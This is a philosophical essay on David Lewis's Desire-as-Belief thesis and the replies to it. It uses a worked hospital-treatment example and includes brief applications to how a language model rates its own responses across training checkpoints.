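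One might object that the facts determine what is good, so factual and evaluative states cannot combine freely. Bradley and List answer that the worlds in question are those the agent can't rule out. Someone who doesn't know the correct theory of value may consider several evaluative states possible given the same facts.

With a credence of 0.4 in treatment and 0.63 in its being good, the patient's credences under this rule are as follows.

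| | Treatment would be good | Treatment would not be good |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment | 0.252 | 0.148 |
| No treatment | 0.378 | 0.222 |

If the letter announces the treatment, the second row drops out and the credence in Å becomes 0.252 ÷ 0.4, which is still 0.63. Any other factual news also leaves this credence unchanged, because multiplying the two credences makes facts and values independent. If the desirability of each factual proposition is defined as the credence in its halo, Desire-as-Belief and Invariance both hold, and they continue to hold after any amount of factual learning.

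The nurse's news that A or Å is true is still a problem, because it eliminates the last cell, which had a probability of 0.222. This raises the credence in Å to 0.81 but leaves the credence in Å given A at 0.63. Bradley and List point out that such news is about both facts and values, and think it natural for it to change an agent's view of one in light of the other.

The main problem with the construction is that it keeps the patient's credence about goodness fixed when factual news should change it. When the patient read that recovery after treatment is more common than it had seemed, the desirability of treatment rose from 0.63 to 0.81. But the credence in a purely evaluative Å stays at 0.63, because factual news cannot change it. Bradley and List acknowledge that some halos may not be purely evaluative, and they find the thesis least objectionable when it applies only to complete specifications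 of the facts.

In the patient's case there are four complete courses of history, one for each combination of treatment and recovery. The patient's credences that each would be good might match the original desirabilities, with 0.9 for having the treatment and recovering, 0 for having it and not recovering, and likewise for the other two. News about recovery rates changes the weights but not these credences, and the averaging rule raises the desirability of treatment without using any belief that "the treatment would be good". This version handles the patient's case correctly, but it doesn't cover most of the beliefs that made the thesis interesting. For example, the voter who chose Meane believed that hiring Meane would be better, not that some complete course of history would be.

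Another problem, even for the restricted version, is that nobody could learn about value from facts. If facts and values are independent, learning that a doctor has recommended the treatment, or that former patients regret having had it, should not change any purely evaluative belief. This is much harder to accept than the claim that values don't follow logically from facts, because facts can be evidence for things they don't entail.

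Suppose the letter itself is evidence about value. The hospital screens its patients, and the patient's credence that the treatment would be good is 0.84 given that the hospital provides it and 0.49 given that it doesn't. The overall credence is 0.4 × 0.84 + 0.6 × 0.49, or 0.63. Bradley and List think there is no longer any reason to insist on Invariance when A and Å are correlated like this. The patient's credence in Å will rise to 0.84 when the letter comes, and Bradley and List would expect the desire for treatment to rise with it.

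Their diagnosis of the proof is that three claims cannot all be true:

- The desire for A always equals the belief that A is good.
- The desire for A never changes when the agent learns that A is true.
- A and the proposition that A is good are sometimes correlated, either before or after the agent learns something admissible.

Humeans give up the claim that desire equals belief. Those who adopt Bradley and List's construction give up the correlations. Defenders of the thesis who think facts can be evidence about value give up Invariance. Bradley and List conclude that Lewis's argument is valid only when one of its premises is false.

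That conclusion is premature, because Jeffrey's rule uses credences given A and so takes account of whatever A is evidence for before the agent learns A. If treatment is worth 1 when it would be good and 0 when it wouldn't, its desirability is already 0.84 before the letter comes. The desirability therefore doesn't have to rise when the letter comes, and the equation already fails before then, because the credence is 0.63.

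To resist this, Bradley and List have to say that the values of worlds themselves change with belief. Their example is a decathlon. Athletes who are good at the high jump and poor at the 100 metres will prefer scoring rules that favour high-jumpers, but if they learn that they will do well in the sprint, they may prefer the opposite rules. This is true, but "the rules favour high-jumpers" covers many worlds in which the athletes perform differently, so its desirability depends on how likely each performance is. In a world that specifies both the rules and the performances, the score is fixed, and the example gives no reason to think that the value of such a world would change.

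### Can an agent learn just anything?

Williams thinks the natural place to resist Lewis's argument is the assumption that coherent credences are closed under conditionalization, meaning that they remain coherent when conditionalized on any proposition with positive probability. Bayesians who say that agents should learn by conditionalization need not accept this. They say how an agent should respond to evidence, whereas closure implies that any proposition could be the whole of the evidence. The patient, for example, never learns only that A or Å is true. They learn that a nurse said something in a particular tone of voice, perhaps for a reason, and all of this might bear on whether the treatment would be good.

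Lewis met the same objection in another debate. His *Probabilities of Conditionals and Conditional Probabilities II* (1986) defends a proof that no proposition "if A, then B" can always have a probability equal to the conditional probability of B given A. An earlier version of the proof had conditionalized on both a proposition and its negation. Opponents objected that if a proposition is specific enough to be someone's total evidence, its negation is too unspecific to be. Lewis agreed and rebuilt the proof using only a finite list of mutually exclusive propositions, each fully describing the evidence a person might receive on some occasion. Another version covers people who never become completely certain of their evidence and so follow Jeffrey's rule.

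The repair also works for desire, where the conflict can arise from news less artificial than "A or Å". Suppose a reliable test is about to tell the patient whether they will recover, but not whether the hospital will provide the treatment. This is the situation in Lewis's first proof. If the credence in Å is to match the desirability of treatment after either result, it must be about 0.47 now, but the desirability is now 0.63.

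The conflict is also quite general, because the two sides of the equation weight the possible evidence differently whenever A makes some of it more likely. This holds whether the evidence is about facts, values or both.

Moving the zero of the desirability scale doesn't help either. If the patient assigns the tautology a desirability of 0.528, the desirability of treatment will be 0.48 after a good test result and 0.45 after a bad one, both below 0.63. A patient who plans to satisfy the equation tomorrow therefore knows today that their credence in Å will fall, whatever the test shows. They would pay 0.63 for a ticket worth 1 if the treatment would be good, then sell it back after the test for less than 0.49. So rejecting Invariance in this way blocks the 1996 proof but does not save the thesis. Bradley and List's restricted version does better, because a complete specification of the facts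 already includes the result of any test.

Williams's doubt about closure goes deeper than the worry about artificial evidence. Williams writes that it is not obvious people can receive purely factual information "whilst leaving entirely unchanged our views" about what is good, all things considered. Perhaps rationality requires beliefs about the good to keep their motivating role, so that a rational person adjusts them whenever factual news would otherwise make them stop matching desires. The patient with the bad test result would then lower their credence in Å to 0, whatever their earlier conditional credence was.

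This is a consistent way to keep the thesis, but it conflicts with Lewis's argument in the 1986 paper that an ideally rational agent conditionalizes, since otherwise a bookmaker could arrange bets on which the agent was sure to lose. Anyone who takes Williams's route has to explain why such losses would not be a sign of irrationality, and to say how large the adjustments should be. Williams regards finding the right rule for receiving factual information as the more interesting challenge. The rule would also need support independent of Desire-as-Belief. When a critic tried to reject closure because closure would ruin an attractive explanation of how people use conditionals, Lewis replied that other explanations were available.

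Campbell accepts Invariance but denies that A and Å are logically independent, which the four-way table requires them to be. Let H be the proposition that a good state of affairs obtains. It is trivially true that H would be good and trivially false that not-H would be, so Desire-as-Belief gives H a desirability of 1 and not-H a desirability of 0. By the averaging rule, the desirability of a tautology is then C(H), and conditionalizing on A gives V(A) = C(H given A). The credence in Å must therefore equal C(H given A). Campbell infers that it is really a conditional credence, which learning A could not change. But Å was supposed to be a proposition, and by Lewis's theorem about conditionals, no proposition can keep its credence equal to a conditional credence through ordinary learning. Campbell anticipates this objection and answers that it would be a different argument from the one Lewis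 gave, resting on results that remain controversial. Even so, a defender of Desire-as-Belief who adopts Campbell's response must also answer the triviality result about conditionals.

### Equality at one time

As Williams observes, the equation can still hold within a single state of mind, and the proof threatens only its survival when new information arrives. The patient could have a credence of 0.63 in Å today, matching the desirability of treatment, and a credence of 0.9 in Å given recovery. A good test result would preserve the match. But the probability axioms would fix the credence in Å given no recovery at about 0.34, and the desirability of treatment after a bad result would be 0, so the two would no longer match.

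How much this matters depends on what the equation is used for. If desiring A is the same thing as believing that A is good, the equation must hold in every coherent state of mind, so a single coherent state where it fails refutes the claim. Someone who only wants to describe an agent's attitudes on a particular day can accept the proof and still report that the agent's degree of desire for A equals its degree of belief that A is good.

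However, such a report may not be very informative. In a passage that Hájek and Pettit quote, Lewis calls it "almost trivial" to find some proposition with the right credence. A credence of 0.63 that it will rain on Thursday would match, but it isn't a belief about the good. The match is more than a coincidence only if someone has identified the proposition as "the treatment would be good" on other grounds, before comparing the numbers.

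## Do causal decision theory or a shifting meaning of "good" rescue the thesis?

Lewis's proofs measure desire by news value and hold Å fixed while the agent learns. Defenders of Desire-as-Belief have tried changing each assumption. Some measure how much an agent wants A by what would happen if someone brought A about. Others let "A is good" express different propositions as the agent's state of mind changes.

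### Learning A and bringing A about

We can suppose that something is true in two ways, which Williams illustrates with the shooting of President Kennedy. If Oswald didn't shoot Kennedy, someone else must have. But if Oswald *hadn't* shot Kennedy, Kennedy would probably have survived. In the first case, we add the supposition to everything else we believe, including that Kennedy was shot. Conditional credence is credence under this kind of supposition. In the second case, we imagine the course of events changed just enough to make the supposition true and ask what would have happened next. Let C(X if A were true) be an agent's credence in X when supposing A in this second way.

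Causal decision theory uses these credences as weights. If O1, O2, … are the possible outcomes, the causal expected utility of A is

U(A) = value of O1 × C(O1 if A were true) + value of O2 × C(O2 if A were true) + …

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* credits Allan Gibbard and William Harper with distinguishing V, an act's news value, from U, a measure of how well the act would achieve the agent's goals.

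V and U rank the options differently in Newcomb's problem. A transparent box contains £1,000. A blue box contains either £1,000,000 or nothing, and the agent may take the blue box alone or both boxes. The night before, a reliable predictor put the million in the blue box only if it predicted that the agent would take that box alone. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* considers an agent who is 95 percent confident that the prediction is correct. V is then £950,000 for taking the blue box alone and £51,000 for taking both. But the choice can't affect what is already in the blue box, so U is always £1,000 higher for taking both.

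Suppose the agent thinks the two choices equally likely. The agent's credence that the million is there is then 0.5, and U(one box) is £500,000. If the agent learns that they will take one box, this credence rises to 0.95, and U(one box) rises to £950,000. V(one box) was £950,000 before the agent learned this, because its weights are already conditional on that choice. So learning A can change U(A) even though it leaves V(A) unchanged.

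Lewis's 1996 proof can therefore no longer rely on Invariance. Byrne and Hájek made this reply in *David Hume, David Lewis, and decision theory*, and Williams notes that Graham Oddie drew a similar moral in 2001. Newcomb's problem also shows how belief and desire could still match. Let A be the proposition that the agent takes one box, and Å the proposition that the blue box contains a million pounds. When the agent learns A, U(A), measured in millions of pounds, rises from 0.5 to 0.95, and so does the credence in Å. Independence fails because A is evidence for Å, but the equation U(A) = C(Å) still holds.

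Lewis accepted causal decision theory for choice but not for desire. In a passage that Collins quotes, Lewis imagines an action that would serve your ends but would also be evidence that you are doomed to some misfortune. He says that you should perform it, because you can't control whether you are doomed, but that you don't desire to, because you want good news. Williams finds some support for this view of desire in what people hope for. Someone who wakes the day after facing Newcomb's problem, with no memory of the choice, would probably hope to have taken one box.

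Byrne and Hájek object to separating what is desirable from what is worth choosing. It does seem odd that someone could want A, all things considered, be able to bring it about, and yet be rational in bringing about its opposite. Collins suspects that the everyday notion of desire doesn't settle this, since intelligent people who share that notion disagree about which boxes to take. If Collins is right, Lewis can't just assume that V measures desire, because his argument is meant to refute his opponents from premises they accept.

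Byrne and Hájek offer two other replies. The first is that Lewis's refutation applies only to hyper-idealised rational agents. But the cognitivist's ideal of harmony between desire and belief is an ideal for just such agents, so the refutation still threatens it. The second is that decision theory cannot express anti-Humeanism. This protects anti-Humeans from Lewis, but Williams thinks it would be bad for everybody if anti-Humeans could not state their view in terms that decision theorists could study.

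### Agents who know the chances

Williams argues that the causal reply only postpones the problem. His four-step proof uses objective chances, which are probabilities in the world rather than in anyone's opinion, such as a fair coin's 1/2 chance of landing heads.

1. Let an agent's credence in every X change from C(X) to C(X if A were true). Supposing A a second time makes no further difference, so U(A) stays the same. This does the job that Invariance did for V.
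2. If Desire-as-Belief holds for U before and after the change, C(Å) must equal C(Å if A were true).
3. Suppose the agent knows the chances. A rational agent's credence in Å then equals the chance of Å, and C(Å if A were true) equals the chance of Å given A. So these two chances must be equal.
4. Now take a second agent who knows that the chances are what the first agent's chances would become if one conditionalized them on "A or Å". The chance of Å is higher for this agent, but the chance of Å given A is the same. The two chances can't be equal for both agents, except in trivial cases.

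Williams acknowledges that the last step assumes the second set of chances is possible. Another possible objection is that claims about value don't have chances strictly between 0 and 1. But some do if recovery is a matter of chance and whether the treatment would be good depends on whether the patient would recover.

A second version of the proof uses dependency hypotheses, from Lewis's formulation of causal decision theory, instead of chances. A dependency hypothesis is a complete account of how the things an agent cares about do and don't depend on what the agent does. If the agent is certain which hypothesis is true, the causal weights are ordinary conditional credences, so U(A) equals V(A) and Lewis's original argument applies again.

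Suppose the hospital allocates the treatment by lottery, and the patient is certain that the probability of recovery is 0.7 with treatment and 0.4 without. Winning the lottery is evidence only of what the treatment would cause, so the treatment is worth 0.63 on either measure, both before and after the letter comes. A change in U(A) can therefore help the causal reply only when A is evidence for something that A would not bring about. A thesis about every rational agent must also cover agents for whom A is not such evidence.

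### Imaging

One formulation of causal decision theory does avoid triviality. It replaces conditionalization with imaging, which Collins explains with a picture from Bas van Fraassen. Possible worlds are points on a table, and the thickness of the mud spread over them represents credence. Conditionalizing on A wipes away all the mud outside the A region. Imaging on A moves the mud from each point outside the region to the nearest point inside it, which represents the A-world most similar to the one the mud came from.

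Let G be the proposition that a good outcome occurs, and let Å be the proposition that if A were true, G would be true. Suppose every world has a value of either 1 or 0. Then U(A) is the probability that ends up on good A-worlds after imaging on A, which equals the probability that started on worlds where Å is true. So U(A) = C(Å) for the same proposition Å, whatever the agent's credences are. Collins proves this for any agent whose weights come from imaging.

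The nurse's news, which broke the equation for V, doesn't break it for U. Suppose the patient cares only about recovery and again divides credence equally among the four combinations of A and Å, where Å now means "if the hospital were to provide the treatment, the patient would recover". U(A) and C(Å) are both 1/2. Learning "A or Å" rules out the worlds in which the patient goes untreated and the treatment wouldn't have worked. U(A) and C(Å) both rise to 2/3, while V(A) stays at 1/2, because imaging on A takes the remaining untreated worlds into account and conditionalizing on A doesn't.

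Williams points out that an evidential theory could also save the thesis by using imaging, with "if A is true" in place of "if A were true", so causation isn't essential to this escape. Few people have wanted such a theory because conditional credences seem to be the right weights for an evidential theory.

He thinks imaging also gives the wrong weights for choice. On some theories of conditionals, including Lewis's and his own, it is simply true that a fair coin wouldn't land heads every time if someone flipped it a billion times. Suppose the devil offers you a game with a long series of flips. You get one sweet for refusing and two for playing, but if you play and every flip lands heads, you go to hell. Imaging gives hell no weight, because you wouldn't get all heads if you played, so playing comes out better. Weighting the outcomes by their chances gives hell a tiny weight, but hell is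 bad enough to make refusing better.

Another theory of conditionals might avoid this result. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that "if the agent were to flip the coin, it would land heads" may be neither true nor false, in which case the credences that imaging needs may not add up to 1 or even exist. But Williams's objection doesn't depend on which theory of conditionals we use. If the weights from imaging always match expected chances, his proof applies, and if they don't, the resulting decision theory will sometimes recommend gambles that are terrible given the known chances. A defender could say that U measures only desire and needn't guide choice, but the main reason for measuring desire with U was that desire and choice should agree.

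The distinction between V and U also matters for a language model's response, which is both an action and evidence. Suppose a model tends to give short answers to easy questions. A short answer is then evidence that the question was easy and so that the answer is right, but shortening an answer wouldn't make the question easier. Across many prompts, the proportion of short answers that are good could therefore be a poor guide to how good an answer would be if someone made the model shorten it. But once the model has processed a single fixed prompt, only chance decides whether it gives y3 or y1, so someone who knows the tuned distribution learns nothing about the question from seeing y3. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* describes a similar argument about a gene that causes both cancer and a desire to smoke: a person who has noticed the desire gets no further evidence from smoking. For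 a fixed prompt, V and U are therefore equal, as in the hospital lottery, and the causal reply doesn't help anyone who wants to read Q as both belief and desire. V and U could still differ for a model that is unsure of its own tendencies, since its response would be evidence about them.

### Letting "good" change its meaning

Hájek and Pettit leave V as it is and reverse the order of the quantifiers in Lewis's thesis. They call the result Indexical Desire-as-Belief:

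For every credence function C and value function V, and for every A, there is an Å such that V(A) = C(Å).

The reference of an indexical word, such as "I" or "now", depends on who uses it and when. If "good" is indexical, "the treatment would be good" could express one proposition before the nurse speaks and another afterwards. The news still raises the patient's credence in the old proposition from 1/2 to 2/3, but their credence in the new one could be 1/2, which matches the unchanged desirability. For this to work, Å has to vary with a single person's credences. Campbell allows only that different people have different halo functions, which isn't enough.

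One of Hájek and Pettit's examples is the subjectivism that G. E. Moore described, on which "it is good that P" means "I approve of P". Another is James Dreier's view that the sentence means roughly that P accords with certain standards, which might be the speaker's own. They also argue that expressivists are committed to something very similar, because people sincerely call a thing good only when they believe they approve of it.

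These views make the meaning of "good" depend on the speaker, but they help less when one speaker learns something. On Dreier's view, a patient who hears the nurse's news without changing standards still means the same thing by "good", so Lewis's proof applies. On the subjectivist theory that Moore described, the content changes, because "I approve" now refers to a later time. But patients usually know whether they approve of a treatment, so their credence that they do will be near 1 or 0 and won't match the treatment's desirability of 0.63.

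"Right" is a better example because its meaning can depend directly on credences. Many consequentialists think the right option is the one with the greatest expected goodness, and some of them mean expected by the person who is choosing. If the patient can choose, and treatment has an expected goodness of 0.63 against 0.46 for going without, then treatment is right by the patient's present credences. If the patient later lowers the probability of recovery after treatment to 0.4, the expected goodness of treatment falls to 0.36 and going without becomes right. The proposition that treatment is right also changes, because it is now about the new credences. Hájek and Pettit extend this to non-consequentialists. A person who thinks that people must keep their own promises, whatever the consequences, still has to act on beliefs about what those promises were and which act would keep them.

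They compare "right" with "rational". To believe that an option is rational, in the decision theorist's sense, is to believe that it has the greatest expected utility by one's own credences and values. The content of that belief changes whenever one's credences do, so the proofs don't cover it. This answers part of Piller's complaint in *Doing What Is Best* that, if Lewis were correct, rationality could not require people to want whatever they believe maximises expected utility.

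But avoiding a disproof doesn't make the equation true. A patient who knows their own credences and values can work out that treatment has the greater expected value, and so should have a credence of 1 that it is right, even though its desirability is still 0.63. A patient who is unsure of their own state of mind could have a lower credence, but nothing guarantees that it would be 0.63. Hájek and Pettit have found beliefs that can accompany a desire through every change of mind, but they haven't shown that these beliefs are equal in strength to the desire.

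### Is the victory too easy?

Lewis anticipated the move and objected to it: "It's too easy, and no anti-Humean should celebrate such an easy victory." If any proposition with the right credence can serve as Å, we have no reason to think that Å is the proposition that A is objectively good.

Hájek and Pettit reply with Lewis's own remark that "a trivial truth is still a truth". They also deny that the indexical thesis has to be trivial. A person with only finitely many different credences may have a degree of desire that matches none of them. In the patient's case, the four possibilities form only 16 propositions, and none has a credence of 0.63, though one has 0.64. The patient would have to distinguish further possibilities, such as whether it will rain on Thursday, before any proposition could match.

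Their more important answer is that a theory of ethics can determine which proposition Å is for each state of mind, so we need not pick Å to fit the numbers. The theory of "right" does this, and it can treat the goodness whose expectation it uses as fully objective. Determining Å this way answers Lewis's complaint about arbitrary choices of Å, but it brings back the problem of the patient who is certain that treatment is right. The match is easy and uninformative when Å can be any proposition, but it may well fail once a theory determines Å.

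Hájek and Pettit concede that their escape may be compatible with the spirit of Hume's position. Hume presumably meant to separate desires from beliefs about a world independent of desire, not from beliefs about how one's own desires are formed. Hájek and Pettit think Lewis's results support that core of Hume's position.

A different objection comes from Lewis's work on conditionals. Van Fraassen had suggested that what "if A, then B" means might depend on the speaker's credences. Lewis answered that conditionals need a fixed interpretation: "Else how are disagreements about a conditional possible, or changes of mind?" "Good" needs a fixed meaning for the same reason. If one doctor calls a treatment good, meaning "I approve of it", and another says it isn't, meaning "I don't", both can be telling the truth.

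Hájek and Pettit answer that the doctors can still have something to argue about if they assume their minds work alike. A difference in attitude would then be a sign that at least one of them had formed an attitude badly or lacked information. This reply is most convincing for "right", since two people with the same values and different credences have an obvious reason to compare their evidence. The reply explains why the conversation is useful, but it doesn't make either doctor's statement false.

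### Two checkpoints, two propositions

The indexical reply also applies to language models. Developers save copies of a model's parameters, called checkpoints, during training. Suppose "y3 is good" means "y3 is good by this model's current standards", and that tuning changes those standards. Lewis's proofs then don't apply to the change from one checkpoint to the next, because there is no single proposition Å whose credence must keep matching the desirability of y3. They still apply to a single checkpoint if a user adds facts to the prompt that change the model's credences but not its standards. The indexical reply avoids the proofs in that case only if "current standards" includes the model's expectations, as "right" does.

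But if the meaning of "good" shifts between checkpoints, their credences are no longer about the same thing. Suppose an earlier checkpoint has a credence of 0.5 that y3 is good and a later one has 0.8. If the standard is fixed, the model has become more confident that y3 meets it. If each checkpoint has its own standard, the two numbers are about different propositions, so the difference of 0.3 doesn't measure a change of opinion, and a credence of 0.8 at both checkpoints wouldn't mean that they agreed.

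If "good" changes its meaning during tuning, we also can't say whether tuning made the model a better judge of its responses. The checkpoints before and after tuning might each be perfectly accurate by their own standards while approving of opposite responses, so training could ruin a model's standards without lowering its score. Following Jeffrey, Collins distinguishes changes in desirability that come from new beliefs from those that come from new values. A developer would want to know which kind tuning had produced, but can't find out by comparing credences in "y3 is good" if the meaning of the words changed along with the values. Hájek and Pettit's answer about disagreement is little help, because it assumes that the two parties are alike and that a difference between them is a sign of error, whereas developers tune a model to make it different.

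They could restore these comparisons by asking both checkpoints about the same written standard, such as whether y3 complies with a particular set of instructions for human raters. That proposition does not change during training, so Lewis's proofs apply to it.

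## Can desire be an expectation of goodness instead?

Bradley and Stefánsson argue that Lewis's thesis would be false even if all of Lewis's proofs against it failed, because it treats goodness as all or nothing. Their counterexample doesn't assume Invariance or involve any learning. It also suggests a better thesis, on which desire matches the amount of good that an agent expects.

### Ann and Bob

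Two of your friends, Ann and Bob, have fallen off a boat, and both will drown unless somebody rescues them. You are almost certain that it would be good if Ann survived, and equally certain about Bob. You also think it would be about twice as desirable for both to survive as for only one.

Suppose the desirability is 0 if neither survives, 0.5 if exactly one does and 1 if both do, and that each has an independent 2 percent chance of rescue. News that Ann will survive doesn't change Bob's chances, so its desirability is 0.02 × 1 + 0.98 × 0.5 = 0.51. According to Desire-as-Belief, 0.51 should also be your credence that Ann's survival would be good, but that credence is about 0.99. Raising the desirability of Ann's survival to 0.99 doesn't help, because the survival of both would then need a desirability of nearly 2, and no credence can exceed 1.

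A defender of the thesis could say that your attitudes are irrational, perhaps because you shouldn't be so sure that Ann's survival would be good. But if saving two people is twice as desirable as saving one, your credence that her survival would be good can't be much above 1/2, the chance of a coin landing heads. Bradley and Stefánsson add that with six friends in the water, your credence about each would have to drop to about 1/6, the chance of rolling a six.

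With credences of 0.9 for saving Ann and 0.95 for saving both, the thesis makes saving both only slightly more than 5 percent better. A defender could also accept that result, and saving both might well be less than twice as good, for example if Ann and Bob hate each other. But people who had already pulled Ann out would still risk a great deal to save Bob, and it's hard to see why that would be irrational.

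Desire-as-Belief fixes the zero of the desirability scale, so "twice as desirable" has a meaning that it would lack if the zero could be moved. If both friends surviving is twice as desirable as just one surviving, you would be indifferent between having just one survive and a gamble with equal chances of saving both or neither.

Someone could accept Lewis's proofs and still say that desire and belief match at a particular moment. The example rules this out because the two differ at a single moment. Measuring desire by U doesn't help, since the consequences of rescuing both friends are still about twice as good as those of rescuing one. Some other proposition may happen to have a credence of 0.51, but it won't be the proposition that Ann's survival would be good.

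### How likely to be good, and how good

Russell and Hawthorne also argue that Desire-as-Belief conflates the probability that something is good with how good it might be. Suppose a box has a 99 percent chance of containing a pair of socks, worth 1, and a 1 percent chance of containing a deadly python, worth −1,000. The expected value of the box is about −9, so you shouldn't want it even though you are 99 percent sure that it would be good to have.

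Several of Lewis's critics have therefore doubted that the thesis fairly states the anti-Humean view. Campbell lists Ruth Weintraub (2007) and Daskal (2010) among those who argue this and then look for a more plausible version that the proofs don't apply to.

According to Gregory's *Might desires be beliefs about normative reasons for action?*, to desire to do something is to believe that you have a normative reason to do it, meaning a consideration that counts in favour of doing it. This theory leaves room for degrees of value, since both reasons and desires vary in strength. The strength of a desire shouldn't be equated with the agent's confidence that a reason exists, because a weak desire can go with complete confidence. For example, someone who has lost an old scarf can be certain of having a reason to buy a new one without thinking it a strong reason. Gregory sets Lewis's objection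 aside in that paper.

But the strength of a desire can't simply be the strength that the agent believes the reason to have, either, because people are often unsure how strong their reasons are. The patient who was evenly split between two hypotheses about the treatment's goodness didn't believe it had any one value. Averaging the possible strengths, weighted by credence, seems closer to how people deliberate. In Gregory's example, someone offers you a spare plane ticket to China. To find out whether you want it, you would think about the sights, the food and the weather, none of which you know for certain.

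### Desire as a conditional credence

If desire is some kind of average, its weights should be conditional on the thing desired, as Jeffrey's are. The smallest repair to Lewis's equation is one that Huw Price proposed in 1989, which Campbell calls Desire as Conditional Belief:

V(A) = C(Å given A).

In the example of the hospital that screens its patients, the patient's credence that the treatment would be good was 0.63 overall but 0.84 given that the hospital provides it. Jeffrey's rule gave treatment a desirability of 0.84, and Price's equation gives the same answer. The equation also still holds after the nurse's news that A or Å is true, which changed the credence in Å but not the credence in Å given A.

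Price's formula still uses a different Å for each A. Lewis considered a simpler one, Desire by Necessity, in which a single proposition G does all the work:

V(A) = C(G given A).

Here G says that a good outcome occurs, whatever A is. Broome (1991), in *Desire, belief and expectation*, had already proposed a more general thesis, Desire-as-Expectation, which allows for many levels of goodness. Let G1, G2, … be propositions that sort the possible worlds by how good they are, so that G1 is true in the worlds that are good to degree g1, and so on. Then

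V(A) = g1 × C(G1 given A) + g2 × C(G2 given A) + …

With only two levels, 1 and 0, this is Desire by Necessity.

Both theses obey Jeffrey's averaging rule, as a rule for desirability must. Take any partition E1, E2, …. The probability axioms alone imply that

C(G given A) = C(G given A and E1) × C(E1 given A) + C(G given A and E2) × C(E2 given A) + …

Under Desire by Necessity, C(G given A) equals V(A) and C(G given A and E1) equals V(A and E1). Substituting these and the corresponding terms for E2, E3, … turns the expansion of C(G given A) into the averaging rule. For Desire-as-Expectation, we expand each C(Gj given A) in the same way, multiply it by gj and add the results. The terms containing C(E1 given A) then sum to V(A and E1) × C(E1 given A), and the same holds for the other members of the partition.

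Bradley and Stefánsson prove the converse for Broome's thesis. If the levels of goodness are levels of desirability, so that every world in G1 has desirability g1, then V(A and G1) is g1. Applying the averaging rule to the partition G1, G2, … gives Broome's formula. So with the levels defined this way, Desire-as-Expectation restates Jeffrey's theory. A causal version follows from the definition of U in the same way, with C(G1 if A were true) in place of C(G1 given A).

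The original patient can satisfy Desire by Necessity. The table splits the credence in each possibility between G and not-G so that the share that goes to G equals the possibility's desirability.

| Possibility | Desirability | Credence with G | Credence without G |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment, recovery | 0.9 | 0.252 | 0.028 |
| Treatment, no recovery | 0 | 0 | 0.120 |
| No treatment, recovery | 1 | 0.240 | 0 |
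| No treatment, no recovery | 0.1 | 0.036 | 0.324 |

The credence in G given treatment is 0.252 ÷ 0.40 = 0.63, which equals the desirability of treatment. If the patient takes the earlier test that tells them whether they will recover, both numbers become 0.9 after a good result and 0 after a bad one. The test made Lewis's equation fail, but conditional credence, like desirability, weights these values by the chance of recovery given treatment, 0.7. Desire by Necessity therefore still holds after any factual news, for an agent who is neither opinionated nor indifferent.

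In the example of the language model with three responses, the column headed "Probability of being good" lists conditional credences of this kind. If G is the proposition that the model gives a good response, the desirability of y3 is 0.8, regardless of how often the model gives y3.

Ann and Bob are a harder case for Desire by Necessity than for Broome. If it's almost certain that Ann's surviving alone would be a good outcome, C(G given that only Ann survives) is close to 1, so again no outcome can count as twice as good. A stricter G could have a credence of 0.5 when exactly one friend survives, but that would represent a definite, middling value as uncertainty. Desire-as-Expectation doesn't need a stricter G. Given that Ann survives, you have a credence of 0.98 that the world is good to degree 0.5 and 0.02 that it's good to degree 1, so the expected goodness is 0.51. You can also be certain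 that her survival would be good to *some* degree.

### "Not the right form"

Lewis did not try to refute Desire by Necessity. Campbell quotes him calling it a "comparatively simple and unproblematic version" of anti-Humeanism. But when Price's equation turned out to be the same thesis stated differently, Lewis dismissed it as "not the right form of anti-Humeanism".

Applying Price's equation to a single possible world, w, shows why it is the same as Lewis's. The proposition that w would be good is either true or false at w, so its credence given w is 1 or 0, and that credence is the desirability of w. By the averaging rule, V(A) is then the credence, given A, that one of the worlds with desirability 1 is actual. If we call that proposition G, Price's equation becomes Lewis's.

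Campbell reconstructs the complaint by separating two Humean claims. The first is that an agent's beliefs don't determine its desires. The second is that two rational agents who started with the same credences and received the same evidence could still want different things. A strong anti-Humean rejects both claims, while a weak anti-Humean rejects only the first. Desire by Necessity is a strong anti-Humean view because G is the same for everyone. Campbell suggests that Lewis didn't bother to attack the strong view because no committed Humean would take it seriously.

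Desire by Necessity also seems unsatisfying because it makes V(G) = C(G given G) = 1, no matter what anyone believes. So the desire for G doesn't come from a belief that G is good, and no change of belief could remove it. The agent uses beliefs only to judge which other things make G likely. A Humean explains the desire for a means in the same way, and would object only to the claim that rationality dictates the end. Lewis's opponent, however, held that coming to believe a thing is good should be enough to make a rational person want it.

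Broome argues that Humeans and anti-Humeans should both accept Desire-as-Expectation, and that neither side needs Desire-as-Belief. As Bradley and Stefánsson report the argument, the two sides agree that people should desire things in proportion to the good they expect from them, but disagree about what makes a world good. Humeans think it is ultimately people's desires, and anti-Humeans deny this. That seems right, but it also means that Desire-as-Expectation can't help decide between them. If an anti-Humean adopts it, the mathematics can neither support nor refute their position against the Humean's.

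### The belief that would have to match

Since the conditional theses work well, one might hope to recover Lewis's equation by finding a proposition whose credence always equals C(G given A). In Campbell's argument, Desire-as-Belief and Invariance together led to V(A) = C(H given A), where H is the proposition that a good state of affairs obtains, and therefore to C(Å) = C(H given A). This implies that Desire-as-Belief is already committed to a proposition of this kind, namely Å.

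Campbell denies that the equation V(A) = C(H given A) makes the thesis a strong form of anti-Humeanism, although it looks like Desire by Necessity. Lewis's claim was that there is one G for all rational agents, whereas Campbell's is that each rational agent has some H, which could differ between two people with the same beliefs. Campbell's claim does preserve weak anti-Humeanism, but it excludes very little because it allows each agent a different H. Given a rich enough stock of propositions, any desirabilities between 0 and 1 can take the form C(H given A). For example, H could be the proposition that the agent wins a lottery, where the agent's credence in winning, given each possible world, equals that world's desirability. To make the claim anti-Humean, we would need some independent reason to think that H is about goodness.

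The equation C(Å) = C(H given A) causes the real trouble, because of what Lewis had proved about conditionals in 1976. The proof carries over directly. Suppose that Å is a fixed proposition and that C(Å) = C(H given A) both now and after the agent learns whether H is true. If the agent learns H, C(H given A) becomes 1, so C(Å) must become 1. If the agent learns not-H, both must become 0. An agent who conditionalizes must therefore already have C(Å given H) = 1 and C(Å given not-H) = 0, and so

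C(Å) = 1 × C(H) + 0 × C(not-H) = C(H).

So C(H given A) = C(H), meaning A makes no difference to whether a good state of affairs obtains. The patient's credence in Å would have to be both 0.63 and 0.528, since the credence in H equals the desirability of a tautology. The only assumption about A is that A-and-H and A-and-not-H both have nonzero credence.

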